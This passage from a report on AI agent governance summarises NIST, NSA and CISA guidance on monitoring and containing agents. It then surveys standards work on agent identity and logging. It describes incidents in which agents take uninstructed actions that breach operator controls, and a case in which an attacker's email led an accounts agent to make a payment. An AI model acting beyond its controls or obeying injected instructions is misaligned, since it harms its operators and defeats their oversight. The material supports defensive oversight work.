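The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA deals more directly with monitoring. Its ten voluntary practices cover incidents in which highly capable agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach their operator's controls. Organisations should watch for unexpected activity, check that the monitors themselves work, keep evidence, and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, though it may also apply to those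 that deploy them. Even if it applied to the company, the accounts agent's payment would probably fall outside it, because an attacker's email prompted the payment and the definition of an incident excludes actions directed by an adversary.

Many other bodies are working on parts of the subject. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) names ISO, the OpenID Foundation and the UN's telecommunications standards body among them. She finds less duplication than one might expect between W3C and the IETF, the two main bodies for web and internet standards. Much of the work she describes concerns how agents prove their identity, obtain access and find one another. Common formats for this would make it easier to log which agent used which tool and with whose permission. A company would still have to decide which log entries require a new assessment.
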